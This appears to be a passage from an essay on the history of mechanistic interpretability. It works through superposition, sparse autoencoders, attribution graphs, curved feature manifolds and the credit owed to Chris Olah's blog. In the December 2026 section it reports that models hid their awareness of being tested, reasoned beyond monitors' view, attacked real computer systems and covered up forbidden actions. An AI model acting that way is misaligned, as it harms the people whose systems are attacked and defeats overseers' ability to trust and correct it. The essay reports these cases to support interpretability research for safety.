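Superposition was a guess until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to show it happening, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The guess was based largely on the car circuit in InceptionV1, which Cammarata now interprets differently.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features correspond to directions in activation space. If feature i has value xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the activations are the sum of the products xᵢWᵢ. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store far more than n features if it tolerates some interference between them.

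The toy model compresses a list of feature values x and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five features and two dimensions, W is a table of two rows and five columns, and each column is one feature's direction. Multiplying by W turns the five numbers in x into two, which give a point in the plane. Multiplying by Wᵀ (W with rows and columns swapped) measures how far that point lies along each feature's direction. The bias b then shifts these five values, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, giving x′. Training pushes x′ toward x, with more weight on the more important features.

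When the features were active most of the time, the model represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

One can check the pentagon by hand. Suppose all five directions have length L and lie 72° apart, and one feature has the value 1. Before the bias is added, that feature's reading is L². The readings of its two neighbors are L² × cos 72°, or 0.309L², and those of the two features 144° away are −0.809L². The active feature should end up at 1 and its neighbors at 0, so L² + b = 1 and 0.309L² + b = 0. This gives L² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The table numbers the features in order around the pentagon.

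| Feature | Output when only 1 is active | Output when 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 | 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 |
| 2 | 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 | 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.45 |
| 3 | −1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 | 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 |
| 4 | −1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 | 0.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 |
| 5 | 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 | 0.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 |

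The model reproduces a single active feature exactly when its value is 1, but a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below about 0.31 comes out as 0. When two features 144° apart both have a value of 1, the model outputs 0 for each and a positive value for the inactive feature between them. The error is smaller for two neighboring features, which both come out as 1.45 instead of 1.

Whether the pentagon is worth using depends on how often features are active at the same time. Suppose all five features matter equally, each is either 0 or 1, and each is active independently of the others. The alternative to the pentagon is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the other three. The total squared error per input is then as follows.

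| How often each feature is active | Two features stored | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

If each feature is active half the time, several are usually active at once, and the pentagon does twice as badly as the alternative. If each is active 1% of the time, two features coincide in only about one input in a thousand. The pentagon's drawback then almost never arises, while the alternative goes wrong every time one of its three missing features appears. Many features of real text and images are similarly rare. A given person's name, for example, is absent from nearly every sentence.

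The two stored numbers in this model are more like the residual stream than neurons in the group's sense, because no activation function acts on them one by one. Other toy models in the study did have such neurons, some polysemantic and others with a single meaning. Small circuits could also calculate absolute values while their features overlapped. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real network noisily simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. They also found preliminary signs that interference contributes to adversarial examples, which Olah had linked to badly stretched manifolds in 2014.

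These results show that networks can use superposition, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They had also chosen the features in their experiments themselves. Real networks come with no such list, and researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. The group's working definition was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular.

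### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition mixes many rare features into a few neurons, it might be possible to unmix them. Mathematicians studying compressed sensing had already shown that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most of the numbers in the long list are zero. But in a real network nobody knows which directions represent the features, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from the activations.

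It is a small separate network with one wide hidden layer. From an activation vector a it computes feature values f = ReLU(Ea + c), usually many more of them than there are neurons, and then rebuilds the vector as a′ = Df + d. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases c and d to minimize

‖a − a′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes having many active features, and λ sets how strongly. Each column of D is one feature's direction, as each column of W was in the toy model. Without the second penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from arbitrary directions. If the activations do consist of sparse features, the penalty should lead the autoencoder to use a few directions that each match a real feature.

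In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and about 131,000 features, and mainly analyzed one with 4,096. It had separate features for things such as Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language, while single neurons responded to mixtures. A blinded human rater scored the features as far more interpretable than the neurons. Larger autoencoders split features into finer ones, which makes it doubtful that a network has one correct list of features.

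*Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, applied the method in May 2024 to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a list of matching passages because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. Other features concerned deception, flattery and bugs in code. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active.

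The reconstructions also leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's version usually makes the model as bad at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed, but wanted to also judge the method by how well people can explain its features. The missing part could be noise, or it could contain the computation a researcher is looking for.

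Cammarata thinks this approach was a mistake because researchers ended up studying the second network instead of the first. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested ordinary neurons in open models without training anything extra. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. If neurons can do this much without extra training, a learned dictionary of features has to be much better to be worth building.

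### Tracing one answer

If features are like a program's variables, the interactions between them are like its instructions. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on these interactions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described a method for tracing them in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Their tool, the cross-layer transcoder, is related to the sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the neurons. The cross-layer kind can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model, as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021. They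 could then calculate the direct effect of one feature on another by multiplying and adding. They made an attribution graph by drawing the active features as points and these effects as arrows, removing everything that barely influenced the answer, and grouping similar features.

In one example, Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both groups then feed into features that promote the word "Austin". So the model worked out the state as an intermediate step, although it wrote nothing about Texas. A weaker arrow straight from Dallas to Austin suggests that a learned association between the cities also contributed.

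The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features and adding the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", and with features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta". If the Texas features had merely accompanied the calculation, the swap should not have produced the new state's capital. This is the same kind of check as the hand-built curve detector in InceptionV1, but less demanding, because the researchers changed only one step and let the rest of the model run as usual.

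They wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including Dallas, come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs contain "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, including the search that makes an induction head interesting.

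### The change of priorities in December 2026

In the following year, some of Anthropic's interpretability work moved away from breaking models into components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in ordinary sentences and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. They used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only the reconstruction and does not guarantee that a description is true, so they checked their findings with other methods. Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde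 and Lindsey reported a version that reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe, as Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey, a lead author of the attribution-graph papers, described a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team now favors research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research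 that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, as Haiku did with Texas, anyone looking for problems has to inspect the activations.

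Lindsey also points out that Claude and other AI systems have already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team has put much of its recent effort into finding out what led a model to act as it did in such cases. For this they need to explain one incident soon, which requires much less than a complete account of the network.

The team also wants to use interpretability to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model in situations the training did not cover. Alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, often generalizes poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

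## What Olah and others credit the blog with

In May 2025, Hacker News users were debating an essay called *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025). It drew on Olah's 2014 piece about manifolds, so he joined the discussion as colah3. He wrote that he had tried very hard to use topology to understand neural networks, and listed *Visualizing MNIST* and *Visualizing Representations* as follow-ups to that attempt. He still found the topological view useful in places, but after a decade of work on the inner workings of networks, he wrote, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". He reported much more success with the linear representation hypothesis and with circuits.

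Olah gives *Visualizing Representations* slightly too little credit when he lists it among his topological attempts. The essay also used differences between word vectors as directions for gender and age, which was one of the ideas that later worked for him.

The essay's author replied that GANs and VAEs, two kinds of image generator, seem to model manifolds explicitly. Olah answered that researchers had found apparently linear representations in those models too, and that linear representations "aren't necessarily in tension with the manifold hypothesis". He also argued that superposition is a natural fit for these models because they usually start from random numbers that follow a bell curve. Superposition implies that each number is the sum of small contributions from many independent features, and the central limit theorem predicts that such sums roughly follow a bell curve. This doesn't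 prove that the models use superposition.

Olah didn't explain why directions and manifolds are compatible, but the months of the year give a simple example. If u and v are perpendicular directions and month m, numbered from 0 to 11, is at cos(30°·m)·u + sin(30°·m)·v, the months lie on a circle, which is a one-dimensional manifold. Every point is still a weighted sum of the same two directions. The circle conflicts only with the stricter claim that every concept has its own single direction and varies only in strength.

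### Counting characters on a curve

Five months after that comment, Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), which Olah co-authored. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Counting the space before the word, "tin" would bring the line to 46, which fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. Haiku receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the count from the lengths of the tokens.

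The researchers averaged Haiku's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten sparse features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the next from about 45 to 65.

A straight line would be simpler but hard to read, because any weighted sum of the activations along it only rises or only falls as the count grows, so it cannot peak at 42. A weighted sum along a bent curve can peak there. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would also work, but would use up 150 dimensions. Olah's 2014 example of an interval in the middle of a line has the same problem, and adding a second unit solved it by bending the line. The mathematical resemblance is real, but Gurnee and colleagues do not mention it.

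Some attention heads then rotate the curve for the current count to line up, at a certain offset, with a similar curve for the line width. Each of these heads responds most strongly when a particular number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of that number. Haiku represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. On a plot of one against the other, a straight diagonal line separates words that fit from words that don't.

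Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line. They also found something like an optical illusion. Inserting "@@", a string that marks positions in listings of code changes, into ordinary text interfered with the counting heads and disrupted the line break.

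All of this is consistent with what Olah wrote about topology. To a topologist, a curve with two ends is a line segment, however much it twists. Haiku's method depends on bends, angles and rotations, which are geometric features that a homeomorphism can change. Several people on Hacker News made the same objection to the essay they were discussing. The word "manifold" has also changed meaning. In 2014 it meant a surface made up of inputs, such as all pictures of dogs, while here it means the possible values of one quantity inside the model.

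None of the study's 79 references is to the blog. The study compares its ten features to the curve detectors of the Circuits thread, which also cover a continuous quantity with overlapping detectors, and it cites a 2023 note on feature manifolds by Olah and Joshua Batson. The documented influences therefore go back only to the Circuits thread. The missing citation is weak evidence about what Olah himself had in mind, since he could remember his own essay without citing it.

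Sparse features also came first in practice. The team had initially tried to work without them but made little progress, partly because it didn't know which quantities to look for. It then used the curve to describe more simply what it had found with the features. Gurnee and colleagues say that stopping at the features incurs a "complexity tax", but they warn that building an explicit curve takes a lot of researchers' time and works best when they already know the variable.

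### Goodfire's stronger claim

In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the first of four posts in Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (May 2026), Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue that networks often do not represent the world as a set of clean directions.

Their main example is a small model that predicts the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's representations of the car's position form a curved string. When the researchers moved an activation along the string, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the string, the image became garbled, or the car jumped to another place because the line crossed the string there. This is good causal evidence about one variable in a toy model, but it doesn't show how often straight-line steering goes wrong in a large language model.

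Geiger and colleagues also object to sparse autoencoders. In a language model they found a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder split this curve among 23 features, with automatic labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about human evolutionary history. A reader would not guess from the labels that the curve was about rhyme. In the counting study, by contrast, autoencoders of different sizes divided that study's curve in much the same sensible way, so the problem seems to vary from case to case.

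The post cites well over a hundred works, but not the blog. For the idea that concepts are directions, it cites Smolensky in 1986, Mikolov and colleagues in 2013, Arora and colleagues in 2016, and work on toy models of superposition from Olah's group.

### The paper that does cite the blog

Of these three groups, only Ren and Lim cite the 2014 essay and work on topology. They use the linking number, which counts how often one closed curve winds through another. Two curves on opposite sides of a flat plane have linking number zero, so a network has to bring the number to zero before a plane can separate them.

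A narrow network can do this only if it can fold the data, and Ren and Lim show that attention, like skip connections, makes folding possible. A modern transformer has both, along with thousands of dimensions and usually an activation function that dips. The models Olah has studied since 2021 can therefore avoid the obstacle in his 2014 theorem in several ways at once, which is probably a large part of why topology gave him so little to work with.

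Ren and Lim point out that wide models still contain narrow layers, and that their results could guide the design of those layers. They also tested whether links matter most for images near them. On photographs of birds and deer, a network with a dipping activation function beat one with ReLU by 6.5 percentage points on the test images closest to a detected link, and by only 0.8 points on those far away. But the closest group had only 31 images, so 6.5 points amounts to about two photographs.

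### Where the histories begin

Histories of the field mostly credit Olah with ideas he published after the blog's essays. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls Olah one of the first to attempt a truly systematic program for opening up neural networks. He dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability from 2014 to 2020, which would include the blog, but he never mentions the blog and places Olah's work "first at Google, and then at OpenAI". His examples, a car detector that looks for wheels below the car and the neurons that feed it, come from the Circuits period. Amodei is Olah's friend and co-founder, and says that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colors his account.

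Wiegreffe (2024), in slides for a talk on the subject, dates the first use of the name "mechanistic interpretability" later still, to March 2020, when Olah and his team published on Distill. Olah wanted to set circuit analysis apart from more common methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. *What is mechanistic interpretability*, a popular introduction, also gives 2020, but it relies on a paper that Wiegreffe co-wrote, so it isn't independent confirmation.

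That paper is by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, who distinguish four meanings of the term:

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research on the causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work from one particular research community |
| Broad cultural | All AI interpretability research, especially on language models |

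The blog's maps of hidden layers count as mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one, because Olah plotted where the vectors lay without testing how the network used them. The narrow cultural sense refers to a community, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) identifies with people associated with Distill's Circuits thread and its successor at Anthropic. Whether the field began in 2014 or 2020 therefore depends partly on how the term is defined, and its meaning is still changing. In the LessWrong discussion *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, one commenter thought it perverse to apply the term to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Another replied that people do use it that way and linked to the posters from a 2026 workshop.

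### Credit for explaining things

The blog gets much more credit for its explanations. Its most celebrated post, *Understanding LSTM Networks*, appeared on 27 August 2015. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a vector c, a kind of memory, from one step of a sequence to the next. At each step it computes new candidate content g and updates the memory:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

The numbers f and i lie between 0 and 1 and act as gates. If f is 1 and i is 0, the memory stays as it was. If f is 0 and i is 1, the new content replaces it. A third gate controls how much of the memory the network outputs. The network learns to set all three gates from its input. Olah explained this with a series of diagrams that add one gate at a time.

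Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体* (roughly, "$20 billion: the most expensive AI blog in history"), reports that scholars have cited this post more than 3,600 times, although no journal or conference published it. The citations are for Olah's explanation of the LSTM, which others invented in 1997. Jay, who writes for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, also traces this explanatory work from the blog to Distill. In 2017 Olah and Carter used the term "research debt" for the extra work that poor notation and missing explanations create for later readers, and Olah put $25,000 of his own money toward a $125,000 prize for clear writing about machine learning.

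### Credit for a career

In November 2026, the month Anthropic listed its shares, people began to credit the blog with Olah's fortune. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion. According to Jay, a widely shared X post claimed that Olah had achieved this with no degree and one excellent blog, and others called it a blog worth $17.8 billion.

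The blog cannot explain the amount, since the other six founders have comparable stakes and didn't write it. It is more reasonable to ask whether the blog got Olah into the field. In the replies to that post, Jeff Dean, who led Google's deep-learning group, recalled asking Google's internship team for Olah. When the team asked which university Olah attended, Dean explained that Olah had a fellowship for leaving university and did not yet have the right to work in the United States.

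This confirms that Dean wanted him badly enough to bend the rules, but Jay writes that a talk Olah gave at Google caught Dean's attention. *Visualizing MNIST* and *Visualizing Representations* came out of the internship that Dean hosted, and the LSTM post is later than both, so none of the three can have won Olah the job. Jay also reports that after an email in 2013, the year before the manifolds essay, Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in Montreal, tried to get Olah into graduate school without a first degree. Jay thinks that people who put Olah's success down to good blogging miss the point, because his aim was to understand networks and blogging was only a tool for that. In a 2020 post for young people who wanted to copy him, Olah stressed his luck and the help he had received, and advised most of them to go to university.

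The acknowledgments in the essays show some of the same connections early on. Olah thanked Dario Amodei in April 2014 and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in 2015. Jay says Olah and Amodei crossed paths during the Google Brain years, when they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) together, but the 2014 essay shows that they were in touch before that. The acknowledgments are reliable evidence of contact but poor evidence that the blog influenced anyone, because authors thank people for helping with an essay, not for learning from it. They also don't show why Olah joined OpenAI in 2018 or left with Amodei to found Anthropic.

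### Other roots

Several ideas associated with Olah have older sources, which people close to him acknowledge fairly openly. Amodei writes that the wish to understand a network's computations is probably as old as neural networks, which go back more than 70 years, and that Olah was unusual in seriously trying to understand everything in them. Amodei also traces the basic idea of superposition to Arora and colleagues in 2016 and, before them, to compressed sensing. Erhan and colleagues worked on feature visualization six years before DeepDream.

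Neuroscientists had already looked for single cells that respond to one person or concept. Amodei compares the first readable neurons in vision models to the best-known example, the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron. Gurnee and colleagues compare their counting features to place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. The counting features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, as number-sensitive cells in brains do. They present these as suggestive parallels, and similar solutions to similar problems can arise independently.

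The case is more direct for research on language. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an interpretability community in natural language processing that developed separately from Olah's. The counting study cites some of that community's work, including a 2016 paper by Shi, Knight and Yuret on how translation networks produce output of the right length, published almost a decade before Anthropic's study of Haiku. It also cites a 2019 method by Hewitt and Manning for finding sentence structure in word representations.
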